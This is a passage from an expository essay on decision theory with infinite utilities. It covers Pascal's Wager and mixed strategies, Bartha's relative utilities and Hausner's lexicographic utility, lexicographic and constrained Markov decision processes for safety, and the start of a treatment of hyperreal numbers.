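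Hájek and Jackson also describe a standard difficulty for regularity. A radium atom could decay at exactly noon, but probability theory spreads the chance of decay smoothly over a continuum of instants, so each exact instant gets probability 0. Ordinary real-valued probabilities therefore can't satisfy regularity everywhere. This does little to rescue the Wager, because most people would give a small but ordinary positive probability to ending up religious after a beer. Hájek says that his appeal to regularity is overkill. The coin toss is enough to show that the argument is invalid, and for the claim about every action he needs only that you give some positive probability to eventually wagering for God, for whatever reason.

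Once infinity is added to the real numbers, a reward maximiser can no longer use expected reward to choose between actions. Suppose one button delivers $I$ for certain, and an agent sitting idle has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing it by accident. Pressing the button and sitting idle both have an expected reward of $\infty$. Expected reward can still rule out an action with no chance of leading to $I$, but an agent that satisfies regularity gives every action some chance of doing so. If the agent also gives some probability to an infinite loss, the expected reward of every action becomes undefined.

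The problem arises even if the agent doesn't believe that infinite reward is available. If the agent gives even a tiny probability to Pascal's being right about its situation, then every action that has infinite expected utility according to Pascal also has infinite expected utility according to the agent. By Hájek's argument, that includes every action the agent might take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* calls this problem Pascal's Revenge.

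### Can the agent just keep rolling?

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, replies that someone who tries a mixed strategy will have to try it again if it fails. Suppose you roll a die to decide whether to wager for God, and the required number doesn't come up. You are back where you started, so if it was rational to roll before, it is rational to roll again. The number will come up eventually with probability 1. Since you can foresee this, Monton says, you may as well skip the dice and wager for God now.

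The strategy need not end that way. In a reply described in the encyclopedia, the philosopher Robertson imagines rolling a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one and so on. The chance of missing every time is

$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac89\cdot\tfrac{15}{16}\cdots=\tfrac12,$$

so you have only an even chance of ever wagering for God. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran and Monton answered that someone able to roll at every instant in a continuum of times would be certain to succeed. They admitted that nobody could physically do this, but thought that you should act as an idealised version of yourself eventually would.

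Hájek and Monton disagree more fundamentally about what happens after a failed roll. Hájek says that your expected utility is still infinite, whatever you do next. Monton compares the failed roll to a losing raffle ticket. A ticket with a 10% chance of winning \$500 is worth \$50 before the draw and nothing once it has lost. That is true of the ticket, but a person who has lost one raffle may still win another. Monton accepts that his argument doesn't help with people who might come to believe without trying, for whom carrying on as before has infinite expected utility.

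He also raises a problem of his own. Deciding to wager for God in 50 years' time has infinite expected utility now, as long as you have some chance of living that long. No failed roll interrupts this plan. Likewise, a reward maximiser that could collect $I$ today would gain nothing by doing so today rather than later.

### Schlesinger's rule

Nobody in this debate thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite reward is as good as a near-certainty of it. In 1994 the philosopher George Schlesinger proposed making this judgement a rule, so that where expected utilities are infinite, one should choose the option with the greatest probability of winning the prize. The rule ranks wagering for God first, followed by the coin toss, the die and the beer. The philosopher Joshua Golding proposed a similar rule the same year, and stated explicitly that finite values make no difference when an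 infinite value is at stake.

The rule leaves some cases unsettled. It doesn't distinguish between $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_3$, which have equal chances of infinite utility. It also gives no guidance on the St Petersburg game, where expected utility is infinite but no single prize is. Hájek and Jackson point out that the rule also complicates the question of what the agent's options are. If you can't decide to believe in God, you have to work out whether trying to believe, intending to believe or something else gives you the best chance of infinite utility.

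The main objection, raised by both Edward McClennen and Roy Sorensen, is that the rule is ad hoc. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Schlesinger's principle lacks the foundational support that maximising expected utility has. With finite prizes we don't need a separate rule, because a greater chance of a good prize already has a higher expected utility. Schlesinger adds the rule only after the calculation has failed, and he doesn't say what is wrong with the calculation.

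But the judgement behind the rule is not arbitrary, because Bartha proves that the better-chances condition follows from his other axioms without continuity. Suppose a lottery gives an 80% chance of $I$ and $Z$ otherwise, and we replace the prize $I$ with an even gamble between $I$ and $Z$. The gamble is worse than getting $I$ for certain, so by the better-prizes condition the new lottery is worse than the old one. The new lottery gives a 40% chance of $I$, so an 80% chance of $I$ must be better than a 40% chance. This argument does not depend on the size of the prize.

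So an agent that satisfies independence already follows Schlesinger's rule whenever it compares two gambles that each offer some chance of $I$ and otherwise the same prize. The problem comes from representing its preferences with the single value $\infty$.

### Infinity as a ratio

Bartha's solution keeps the extended reals but uses them to measure ratios between gaps on the utility scale, which don't depend on the choice of zero point and unit. For three outcomes with ordinary utilities, where $Z$ is the worst, he defines the relative utility of $A$ to $B$ as

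$$U(A,B;Z)=\frac{u(A)-u(Z)}{u(B)-u(Z)}.$$

This is $A$'s distance from $Z$ divided by $B$'s distance from $Z$. He calls $Z$ the base-point. In the holiday example, with Amsterdam as the base-point, the utility of Cardiff relative to Bangkok is $4/3$ on both scales.

For ordinary preferences this is just a longer way of writing the same information. The benefit comes when no real-valued $u$ exists, because we can get the ratio directly from the agent's choices. Suppose that $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $Z$. Offer the agent gambles between $A$ and $Z$, and find the threshold $\alpha$ such that the gamble is better than $B$ at every chance of $A$ above $\alpha$ and worse than $B$ at every chance below it. Then

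$$U(A,B;Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha} \qquad\text{and}\qquad U(B,A;Z)=\alpha,$$

where $1/0$ counts as $\infty$. If the agent is indifferent between $A$ and $B$, both values are 1. Continuity would require the agent to be exactly indifferent at the threshold. Bartha requires only that there be a threshold, and there always is one if the agent prefers better chances.

A threshold of 1/4 means that $A$ is four times as good as $B$. Infinite relative utility is the case where the threshold is 0:

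$$U(A,B;Z)=\infty \quad\text{if and only if}\quad pA+(1-p)Z \succeq B \ \text{ for every } 0<p\le 1,$$

where $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". The right-hand side mentions only preferences between gambles, so the definition doesn't presuppose that we know what an infinite amount of value is. Our reward maximiser has $U(I,F;Z)=\infty$ and $U(F,I;Z)=0$.

At the opposite extreme, a threshold of 1 gives a relative utility of 1, which can mean either that the agent is indifferent between two outcomes or that it prefers one by too little to justify any risk of the base-point. For example, let $I^+$ be infinite reward together with some small extra benefit that the agent cares about. The agent prefers $I^+$ to $I$, but it won't accept any risk of ending up with $Z$ to get the extra benefit, so the threshold and $U(I^+,I;Z)$ are both 1.

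Bartha's theorem shows that these ratios behave as utilities should. Suppose an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, satisfy the better-prizes and better-chances conditions, and treat compound lotteries according to the probability calculus. Suppose also that the agent isn't indifferent among all outcomes. Then there is exactly one function $U$ with the properties of a ratio, whose values are extended real numbers no less than 0. If $U(A,B;Z)$ is greater than 1, the agent prefers $A$, and if it is less than 1, the agent prefers $B$. Swapping $A$ and $B$ turns the value into its reciprocal. Most importantly,

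$$U(pA+(1-p)A',\,B;\,Z)=p\,U(A,B;Z)+(1-p)\,U(A',B;Z),$$

so the relative utility of a gamble is the average of the relative utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The theorem does not assume continuity. This answers McClennen's objection, since it gives an agent with infinite preferences a reason to calculate expected values.

### The Wager in relative utilities

To choose among several actions, the agent needs a fixed outcome to put in place of $B$. Bartha proves that the best outcome can be used if there are finitely many actions and finitely many possible states of the world. In the Wager, the best outcome is salvation. Relative to salvation, salvation itself has a utility of 1 and every worldly outcome has a utility of 0.

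| | God exists (probability $q$) | God does not exist (probability $1-q$) | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 1 | 0 | $q$ |
| Wager for God with probability $p$ | $p$ | 0 | $pq$ |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If $q$ is 1/10, wagering for God scores 1/10, the coin toss 1/20 and the die roll 1/60. Going for a beer scores its small chance of leading to the infinite reward. The options no longer all tie, and their ranking agrees with Schlesinger's rule, which now follows from a general theory of preference.

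This table looks like the scale that Jordan Howard Sobel complained about, on which every worldly good measures 0. Bartha answers that the table is only one view of the agent's preferences. To compare worldly goods with each other, we put a worldly outcome in the denominator. For example, if we measure the finite utilities from the base-point, then relative to wagering against God when there is no God, the top row becomes $\infty$ and $f_1/f_3$, and the bottom row becomes $f_2/f_3$ and 1. This table distinguishes the worldly outcomes, but no single table both ranks them and separates the mixed strategies. If we use this one to choose an action, the coin toss again ties with the outright wager, because both have an expected relative utility of $\infty$.

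Relative utilities can also handle infinite losses. The base-point has to be at least as bad as every other outcome in the problem, so for $G_4$, $G_5$ and $G_6$ we take the infinite loss as $Z$ and the infinite gain as the best outcome. The loss then scores 0 and the gain scores 1, so the gambles score 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. This is the ranking Chen and Rubio wanted, and we never have to subtract infinity from infinity to get it.

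If finite outcomes are also possible, where they fall between the infinite loss and the infinite gain depends on the agent. Bartha recommends giving them a value of 1, so the agent would not risk damnation even for salvation. He compares this to looking at distant stars, which seem equally far away although some are much further than others. An agent that regarded an even chance of infinite gain or infinite loss as roughly equivalent to an ordinary life would give finite outcomes a value of 1/2. Extended-real utilities cannot represent this difference between the two agents, because the value of the even gamble is undefined for both.

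Bartha gives a non-theological example in which a man called Alex meets a robber. If the robber is murderous, Alex will certainly die if he cooperates. If he flees, he will escape a slow robber but die more brutally if the robber is fast. If the robber is not murderous, Alex survives either way. When being murdered has a utility of $-\infty$, fleeing and cooperating both have an expected utility of $-\infty$, so Alex has no basis for choosing between them. If the brutal murder is instead the base-point, and every outcome in which Alex survives has Bartha's recommended value of 1, both kinds of murder score 0. Fleeing is then at least as good as cooperating in every case, and better if the robber is murderous but slow.

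### Ties that remain

Measuring everything against the best outcome can hide smaller differences between actions. The method finds the actions that are "$Z$-optimal", meaning that no alternative is better by enough to register when measured from the base-point $Z$. These include every optimal action, but can also include actions that are not optimal. This causes no problem in the Wager, where only the outright wager is $Z$-optimal. But in $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_3$, gaining 10,000 and losing 10,000 both count as 0 relative to infinite reward, so all three gambles score 1/2, which is the tie that troubled Chen and Rubio.

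Bartha therefore adds a second step. If several actions tie, the agent strikes out any that another action dominates, moves the base-point up to the worst outcome that is still possible, and calculates again. It repeats this until one action is left. This settles the choice among the three coin flips immediately, because $G_2$ dominates the others. The step also helps when the base-point is an infinite loss. On Bartha's recommended values, every action that is certain to avoid the loss scores 1, whatever its chance of infinite reward. Once the agent has struck out the actions that risk the loss, it can use an ordinary outcome as the base-point and choose among the rest by their chance of infinite reward.

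This procedure doesn't resolve every tie. Suppose two options both give $I$ if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, a second fair coin decides the outcome. One option gives 100 units if the second coin lands heads and nothing on tails. The other gives nothing on heads and 10 units on tails. Both options score 1/2 relative to $I$. Neither dominates the other, so the agent strikes out nothing, the worst possible outcome is still $Z$, and recalculating gives the same tie.

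But an agent that maximises expected reward in finite gambles prefers an even chance of 100 units to an even chance of 10, so the better-prizes condition requires it to prefer the option that offers 100. Its relative utilities contain the information it needs, since 100 units have a utility of 10 relative to 10 units. To use this information, the agent has to compare the chances of $I$ first and then, if these are equal, the expected finite rewards.

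## Ranking by levels: lexicographic utility

If an agent compares chances of $I$ first, and expected finite rewards only when those chances are equal, we need two numbers to describe each lottery. We can give every outcome a pair of utilities,

$$u(I)=(1,0), \qquad u(x)=(0,x),$$

where $x$ stands for a history with $x$ units of finite reward, so $Z$ is $(0,0)$ and $F$ is $(0,1)$. The utility of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, which we work out separately for each entry. A lottery that gives $I$ with probability $p$, and otherwise finite rewards averaging $m$, has a utility of $(p,\,(1-p)m)$.

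The agent compares these pairs lexicographically, much as a dictionary orders words. The larger first entry wins, and the second entry counts only if the first entries are equal. With longer lists, the first entry that differs decides the comparison, and later entries make no difference. Here are four lotteries, from best to worst:

| Lottery | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1% chance of $I$, otherwise 5 units | (0.01, 4.95) |
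| 1% chance of $I$, otherwise nothing | (0.01, 0) |
| 0.9% chance of $I$, otherwise 1,000 units | (0.009, 991) |
| 1,000 units for certain | (0, 1,000) |

A 1% chance of $I$ with nothing otherwise ranks above a 0.9% chance of $I$ with 1,000 units otherwise, because 0.01 is more than 0.009. But the first gamble ranks below a 1% chance of $I$ with 5 units otherwise, because the chances of $I$ are equal and its second entry is lower.

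Pairs also rank two options that Bartha's ratios left tied. Both options give $I$ if a coin lands heads. On tails, one gives an even chance of 100 units and the other an even chance of 10. Their utilities are (0.5, 25) and (0.5, 2.5), so the agent prefers the first. The coin flips $G_2$, $G_1$ and $G_3$ likewise have utilities of (0.5, 5,000), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, −5,000).

We can also include an infinite loss, but its utility depends on the agent. If the agent considers an even chance of $I$ or the loss as good as $Z$, the loss has utility $(-1,0)$. If the agent would not risk the loss for any chance of $I$, its utilities need a third entry, such as $(-1,0,0)$ for the loss, $(0,1,0)$ for $I$ and $(0,0,x)$ for finite rewards.

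### Where the priority comes from

The rule that chances of $I$ come first follows from independence and the definition of an infinite outcome. The middle two lotteries in the table both include a 0.9% chance of $I$, so by independence we can remove this shared part and rescale the rest. The first lottery becomes about a 0.1% chance of $I$ with nothing otherwise, and the second becomes 1,000 units for certain. Since $I$ is an infinite outcome, the first is better.

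Herzberg proves that the lottery with the higher chance of the infinite outcome $I$ is always preferred, whatever the finite rewards. If two lotteries have the same chance of $I$, removing $I$ from both leaves lotteries over finite rewards. Continuity holds there, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides an ordinary utility function $U$ for these lotteries. A lottery with chance $p$ of $I$ then has lexicographic utility $(p,(1-p)U)$, where $U$ is the utility of its finite part.

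The construction extends to several infinite outcomes, each infinitely better than everything below it. The first entry in the utility list is the chance of the best outcome. The remaining entries are the utility list for the lottery given that the best outcome doesn't occur, multiplied by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose $J$ is infinitely better than $I$, and a lottery gives $J$ with probability 10%, $I$ with probability 45% and 8 units otherwise. Its utility is (0.1, 0.45, 3.6).

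### Why one number is not enough

We have seen that real numbers can put the outcomes in order, but that this agent's preferences can't be represented as maximising the expected value of a real-valued function. In fact, no function that assigns a real number to each lottery puts all the lotteries in the right order, whether or not those numbers are expected values. This is true even if $Z$, $F$ and $I$ are the only outcomes.

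For each probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, let $A_p$ be the lottery that gives $I$ with probability $p$ and $Z$ otherwise. Let $B_p$ be the same lottery with $F$ in place of $Z$. Suppose a real-valued function $f$ ranks all lotteries.

1. The agent prefers $B_p$ to $A_p$, so $f(B_p)$ is greater than $f(A_p)$. There is an interval of real numbers between them.
2. If $q$ is greater than $p$, the agent prefers $A_q$ to $B_p$, because $A_q$ has the higher chance of $I$. So the whole interval for $q$ lies above the whole interval for $p$, and the two do not overlap.
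3. Every interval of real numbers contains a fraction. Since the intervals do not overlap, each probability has a different fraction in its interval.
4. We can put all fractions in a numbered list, but we can't do this for all the probabilities between 0 and 1. There are therefore too few fractions to go round, and $f$ cannot exist.

The lexicographic ordering of the points of a plane is a classic counterexample in economics. Suppes (1955), in *Decision Processes*, a review of a book with the same title, gives it as a ranking that no numerical function can represent, while describing a chapter by the economist Gerard Debreu on when such a function exists. The function would need a separate interval of the line for each value of the first coordinate, and the line doesn't have room for that many intervals, even though, as Shakerinava and colleagues point out, a square contains no more points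 than a line does.

The proof relies on the agent considering every real probability. If the agent considers only probabilities that are fractions, and its possible outcomes can be put in a numbered list, then its lotteries can also be listed as $L_1, L_2, L_3$ and so on. We can then give each lottery the sum of $1/2^n$ over every $n$ for which $L_n$ is worse than it. A better lottery always gets a larger number, because its sum includes every term in the worse lottery's sum, plus a term for the worse lottery itself. However, these numbers can't be used to calculate expected values, and adding a lottery to the list can change them all.

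### Hausner's theorem

Our agent was easy to describe because we knew what it cared about most. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that the same kind of description works for any agent that satisfies the axioms other than continuity. He developed the theory for the RAND Corporation in 1952 and published it in 1954 in the book that Suppes reviewed. Suppes found the book's articles uneven but counted Hausner's among those with definitive results.

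According to the theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and independent if and only if we can give each outcome a list of real numbers such that

- the list for a lottery is the average of the lists for its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and
- the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its list is lexicographically greater.

If continuity also holds, the utility vector needs only one entry, which gives the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. So an agent that satisfies the other three axioms but violates continuity must rank lotteries by levels.

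The levels come from comparing gaps between outcomes. Suppose the agent prefers $A$ to $B$ and $C$ to $D$. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, count the gap between $A$ and $B$ as infinitely larger than the gap between $C$ and $D$ if

$$\varepsilon A+(1-\varepsilon)D \succ \varepsilon B+(1-\varepsilon)C \quad\text{for every } 0<\varepsilon\le 1.$$

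The gap between $A$ and $B$ is infinitely larger than the gap between $C$ and $D$ if even a tiny chance of getting $A$ instead of $B$ makes up for almost certainly getting $D$ instead of $C$. For our agent, the gap between $I$ and $Z$ is infinitely larger than the gap between 1,000 units and $Z$. Two gaps belong to the same level if neither is infinitely larger than the other, and each level gets one entry in the list. Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) also derives the hierarchy by sorting preference intervals into classes.

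McCarthy and colleagues drop completeness as well, and prove that an agent with transitive and independent preferences can be described by a family of lexicographic utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the family ranks it at least as high. If two functions rank the lotteries in opposite orders, the agent neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

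### What the numbers mean

The lists are not unique. With two levels, we can replace $(u_1,u_2)$ with

$$(a_1u_1+b_1,\;\; c\,u_1+a_2u_2+b_2),$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are positive and the other constants can be any real numbers. Every other pair that represents the same preferences has this form. The first entry has its own unit and zero point, exactly like an ordinary utility. So does the second, but we can also add any multiple of the first entry to it. This makes no difference to the agent's choices, because the second entry matters only when the first entries tie, and then we have added the same amount to both sides. With more levels, we can likewise add multiples of any earlier entry to a later one, but not the other way round.

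As a result, some natural questions about infinite reward have no answer. One is how many times better $I$ is than $F$, since we could change $u(I)$ from $(1,0)$ to $(1{,}000,0)$ without altering any preference. Another is how much finite reward $I$ contains. Changing $u(I)$ to $(1,\,1{,}000{,}000)$ turns (0.01, 0) and (0.01, 4.95) into (0.01, 10,000) and (0.01, 10,004.95), but the difference is still 4.95, so their ranking stays the same.

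But the difference between two outcomes on the same level is meaningful. Bartha's ratios show only that the small extra benefit in $I^+$ isn't worth any risk of $Z$, while pairs also record the size of that benefit. If the agent is indifferent between an even chance of $I^+$ or $Z$ and an even chance of $I$ or $F$, then the extra benefit is worth exactly one unit, and $u(I^+)$ is $(1,1)$.

### How many levels?

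Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem with finitely many entries, which is correct if there are finitely many outcomes. With $n$ outcomes, $n-1$ entries are always enough, so $Z$, $F$ and $I$ need at most two. But Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, notes that Hausner's axioms in general yield lists with infinitely many entries, and that Hausner guaranteed finite lists only when the space of lotteries has finitely many dimensions.

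Suppose an agent hears a bell ring a finite number of times and values each extra ring infinitely more than all the earlier ones. To compare two lotteries, it finds the largest number of rings whose probability differs between them, and prefers the lottery that makes that number more likely. These preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy independence.

Suppose lists of $d$ entries could represent these preferences. For each number of rings above zero, there would be a first entry where its list differs from the list for no rings. This entry must come earlier for two rings than for one. If it came in the same place, a small enough chance of two rings would be worse than one ring for certain. For three rings, it must come earlier still, and so on. Each list has only $d$ places, so $d+1$ rings are too many.

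In this example there is no most important level, because every outcome has something infinitely better above it. The agent can still make comparisons, since two lotteries with finitely many possible results always have a highest level at which they differ. McCarthy and colleagues extend the theorem to cover such cases. They prove that the levels can come in any order whatsoever, including one with no top or one with further levels between any two. (Lotteries with infinitely many possible results, such as the St Petersburg game, raise difficulties of their own.)

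Nakamura gives an axiom that limits the number of levels to $n$. For $n=1$ it is a form of continuity. For $n=2$, take any four outcomes $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, in order from best to worst. If every nonzero chance of $A$, with $C$ otherwise, is better than $B$ for certain, then the axiom requires some nonzero chance of $B$, with $D$ otherwise, to be worse than $C$ for certain. Our agent satisfies this when the outcomes are $I$, two units, one unit and nothing. Any chance of $I$, with one unit otherwise, is better than two units for certain, but a 40% chance of two units, with nothing otherwise, is worse than one unit for certain. The agent listening to the bell violates the axiom, because the second step is infinite too.

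### Rewards that arrive one step at a time

The theorem gives a utility to a complete history, while a reward maximiser collects reward as it goes along. Shakerinava and colleagues connect the two. They start with an infinitely bad outcome, which they interpret as a critical safety failure, and assume an axiom called Safety First. If $D$ is the disaster and $p$ and $q$ are any lotteries over safe outcomes, then

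$$\varepsilon D+(1-\varepsilon)p \prec q \quad\text{for every } \varepsilon>0.$$

In this ranking, any lottery that risks disaster, however small the risk and whatever else the lottery offers, is worse than any safe lottery. Completeness, transitivity and independence are assumed for all lotteries, but continuity is assumed only for safe ones. The agent is also assumed not to be indifferent among all safe outcomes.

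These assumptions settle the number of levels, which Hausner's theorem leaves open. The agent has a two-level utility function in which disaster is $(-1,0)$ and a safe outcome with ordinary utility $v$ is $(0,v)$. A lottery with a probability $\alpha$ of safety, and an average utility of $v$ if safe, gets

$$(\alpha-1,\;\alpha v).$$

For example, if a lottery has a 1/3 chance of disaster, a 1/2 chance of an outcome worth 8 and a 1/6 chance of one worth 4, its utility is $(-1/3,\,14/3)$. The agent first minimises its chance of disaster, then uses ordinary expected utility to choose among equally safe options.

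The next step is to treat a history as a sequence of events and assume that preferences are memoryless, meaning that adding the same event to the start of every history either leaves the agent's ranking of those histories unchanged or makes the agent indifferent among them all. In the second case the event is terminal, because nothing after it matters to the agent.

For preferences with finitely many levels, memorylessness gives each event $e$ a list of rewards $r(e)$ and a multiplier $\Gamma(e)$ such that

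$$u(e\cdot\tau)=r(e)+\Gamma(e)\,u(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the rest of the history and an empty history has a utility of zero. The proof relies on the uniqueness condition. If adding $e$ to the beginning leaves the ranking unchanged, then the utilities with $e$ and the utilities without it represent the same preferences. One must therefore be a permitted rescaling of the other. The constants we add in the rescaling are the rewards for $e$, and the multipliers play the role of a discount factor. (The theorem as published doesn't say that the number of levels has to be finite, but the agent with the bell is memoryless too and needs infinitely many.)

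For the infinitely bad outcome, the formula for an event that doesn't end the history becomes

$$u(e\cdot\tau)=\bigl(u_1(\tau),\;(1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\bigr).$$

Suppose an event yields 10 units, its multiplier $\gamma(e)$ is 0.9, and what follows has a 20% chance of disaster and otherwise an average utility of 50. What follows has utility $(-0.2, 40)$. Adding the event in front changes the second entry to $0.8\times 10+0.9\times 40=44$ and leaves the first at $-0.2$. Only 80% of the 10 units count because a later disaster would cancel them.

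An agent of this kind is indifferent between disaster today and disaster after a thousand pleasant years, since both have utility $(-1,0)$. This follows from Safety First, which makes every outcome either exactly as bad as $D$ or infinitely better. Many people who dread a catastrophe would rather have it later, and we would need a less restrictive axiom to describe them.

### Does a best policy still exist?

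A Markov decision process is the standard model of repeated choice in reinforcement learning. The agent is in one of several states and chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. Ordinary finite processes with discounting always have a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. The agent can therefore choose its action from the current state alone, without remembering the past or choosing at random.

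Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this remains true with lexicographic rewards, provided that each level discounts its own future by a multiplier below 1. The agent first solves the top level alone, which is an ordinary decision process, and then deletes every action that is not optimal at that level. The remaining policies all tie at the top level, so the agent can solve the second level the same way, and so on down the list. Continuity is therefore not needed for a best policy to exist.

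The theorem doesn't directly cover the paper's example of disaster, because a later disaster there is as bad as an earlier one, which makes the multiplier for the first entry exactly 1. But the conclusion still holds if the multiplier for the second entry is below 1. Each state has a lowest achievable chance of disaster, and the agent will achieve it if it never takes an action that raises this minimum. After deleting the actions that do, the agent can solve the second level as before.

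With infinite reward instead of disaster, the conclusion can fail. Herzberg's pairs give the mirror image of the formula:

$$u(e\cdot\tau)=\bigl(u_1(\tau),\;(1-u_1(\tau))\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\bigr).$$

Suppose an agent can press a button that ends the game and gives either $I$ or nothing with equal probability, or it can wait, which gives one unit of reward and leaves it in the same state. Pressing immediately is worth (0.5, 0). With a multiplier of 0.9, waiting once before pressing is worth (0.5, 0.5), and waiting twice is worth (0.5, 0.95). Each extra wait is an improvement because it adds finite reward without reducing the chance of $I$. But an agent that waits forever never gets $I$, so there is no best policy.

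A deadline solves the problem, because the agent can wait until the last moment. Otherwise, we could discount the first entry too, so that it is 0.45 instead of 0.5 if the agent presses after one wait. The theorem then applies, and the agent presses immediately. But its preferences have changed, since it now gives up any finite reward to get infinite reward one step sooner. If an agent doesn't mind when infinite reward arrives, lexicographic utility represents its preferences correctly, and no choice is best.

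### Limits and penalties

Engineers often handle safety by setting a limit instead of using levels. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises expected reward while keeping the expected value of some other quantity, such as the chance of an accident, within a fixed bound. Shakerinava and colleagues contrast the two approaches, noting that in a constrained process an optimal policy may need to randomise, and the best stationary policy can depend on where the agent starts.

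For example, suppose the limit on the chance of disaster is 1%, and the agent must choose between a safe action that gives no reward and a risky action that gives 10 units of reward with a 2% chance of disaster. The risky action exceeds the limit, but a fair coin toss between the two actions has only a 1% chance of disaster and gives 5 units on average, so it is the best policy. An agent that ranks by levels picks the safe action. The constrained agent also violates independence. It prefers the safe action to the risky one, so independence requires it to prefer the safe action to the coin toss, but it prefers the coin toss.

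A third approach subtracts a penalty for risk from the reward, which amounts to giving disaster a large finite disutility. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the approaches on a route-planning problem in which the shortest path crosses a dangerous region. The agent with a penalty cuts through part of the region to save distance. The lexicographic agent goes all the way round, as does a constrained agent whose limit is zero.

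They acknowledge that levels are appropriate only where one objective can't be traded for another, which may be uncommon in practice. They also say that ordinary rewards may be enough for a particular task if the environment is known and fixed.

### Do the lower levels ever matter?

The second entry counts only when the first entries are exactly equal, and *VNM expected utility theory* points out that agents will rarely face such a tie. An agent that can't yet tell which option gives the better chance of what matters most should usually keep thinking until it can. The essay's most plausible exception is someone bidding in the last seconds of two eBay auctions for socks. If time runs out before they can work out which colour improves their chances of immortality more, they can reasonably pick the colour they like.

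Regularity makes this objection stronger. An agent that gives every action some chance of leading to $I$ will hardly ever assign two actions exactly the same probability of doing so. A difference in the twentieth decimal place is enough to determine its choice, even if it may pass up a million units of reward as a result. The agent would still have preferences about finite reward, but they would almost never affect what it does.

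Exact ties are more common when the rules of a problem fix the probabilities. In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent moves between coloured states, some of which carry a 10% risk of disaster at each move. The agent gives up a high reward in one state to take a safer route, but goes where the reward is higher in another state because both directions are equally safe. Nakamura describes an investor who prefers gambles with higher expected returns and breaks ties by choosing the one with lower variance. Giving $x$ dollars a utility of $(x,-x^2)$ represents these preferences. An even chance of \$0 or \$100 has the same expected return as \$50 for certain, so the investor would choose the certain \$50 for its lower variance.

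Another response is to treat small differences in the chance of $I$ as ties, so that finite reward matters more often. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm for lexicographic decision processes that allows each objective some slack. But an agent that applied a fixed tolerance to every pair of options could have cyclic preferences. Suppose it ignores differences of less than 0.1 percentage points in the chance of $I$. It then prefers a 0.92% chance with one unit otherwise to a 1% chance with nothing otherwise, and a 0.84% chance with two units otherwise to the 0.92% chance. But it prefers the 1% chance to the 0.84% chance, because the difference of 0.16 points exceeds the tolerance.

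*VNM expected utility theory* instead argues that, because ties at the top level are rare, an ordinary utility function for that level will almost always give the right answer. The essay therefore suggests reading ordinary utility as a record of only the strongest preferences in a given context. A preference counts as strong if it is comparable, in some non-zero ratio, to the strongest preferences about the outcomes being considered. Indifference between two options then means only that the agent won't give up any chance of something important to get one rather than the other.

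On this reading, someone can have one utility function for a large context that includes immortality and another for a small context of socks and ice cream. They use the small one only when the large one ranks two options equally, so the two form a lexicographic pair. The essay applies this to a remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he would not give up an 80% chance of living forever for a slightly higher chance of any finite lifespan, however long. An ordinary utility function for the large context can represent this preference, because the chance of living forever is 80% under the first option and zero under the second.

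This makes continuity much less demanding, because your taste in socks doesn't affect the utilities in a context that includes your life. In any context that includes $I$, our agent's utility function assigns 1 to $I$ and 0 to every finite reward. Sobel objected to this scale, but on the contextual reading the zeros mean only that no worldly good is worth giving up any chance of $I$, which is true for our agent.

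But this saves continuity by changing what the utility function describes. The original question was how to represent all of an agent's preferences, and a function that assigns 0 to both $F$ and $Z$ omits the preference between them, so we need the second function to represent it. An agent that satisfies regularity also has difficulty getting into the small context, because it thinks that even its choice of socks might slightly affect its chance of $I$.

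## Utilities that are infinite numbers: hyperreals and surreals

Lexicographic utility describes each lottery with a list of numbers, but an expected utility is normally a single number. The extended reals include $\infty$ as a single value, but this fails because half of $\infty$ is still $\infty$. The hyperreal and surreal numbers include infinite numbers that obey the ordinary rules of algebra, so halving a positive infinite number makes it smaller and adding 1 makes it larger.

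### Hyperreals: sequences of real numbers

A hyperreal number is an endless sequence of real numbers, together with a rule for when two sequences count as the same number. The real number 5 becomes the sequence (5, 5, 5, …). Let $\omega$ be the sequence (1, 2, 3, …). Arithmetic works one position at a time, so

$$\omega+1=(2,3,4,\ldots), \quad \tfrac{\omega}{2}=(\tfrac12,1,\tfrac32,\ldots), \quad \omega-\omega=(0,0,0,\ldots)=0, \quad \tfrac{1}{\omega}=(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\ldots).$$

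At every position, $\omega$ is greater than $\omega/2$ and less than $\omega+1$. It exceeds a million only after the first million positions. If we ignore finitely many exceptions like these, $\omega$ is greater than every real number. By the same reasoning, $1/\omega$ is infinitesimal, meaning it is greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number.

Sequences such as (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) are harder to compare, because each is ahead half the time. We have to decide in advance which sets of positions are "large". One number is then greater than another if it is ahead on a large set of positions, and the two are equal if they agree on a large set. The large sets must satisfy four conditions:

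- No finite set is large.
- For any set of positions, either that set or the set of all other positions is large, but not both.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The overlap of two large sets is large.

Mathematicians call a collection of sets with these properties a free ultrafilter. In the awkward case, the second condition makes either the odd positions or the even positions large, so one of the two sequences equals 1 and the other equals 0. The fourth condition prevents cycles. If $a$ is ahead of $b$ on one large set and $b$ is ahead of $c$ on another, then $a$ is ahead of $c$ wherever the two sets overlap, and that overlap is also large.

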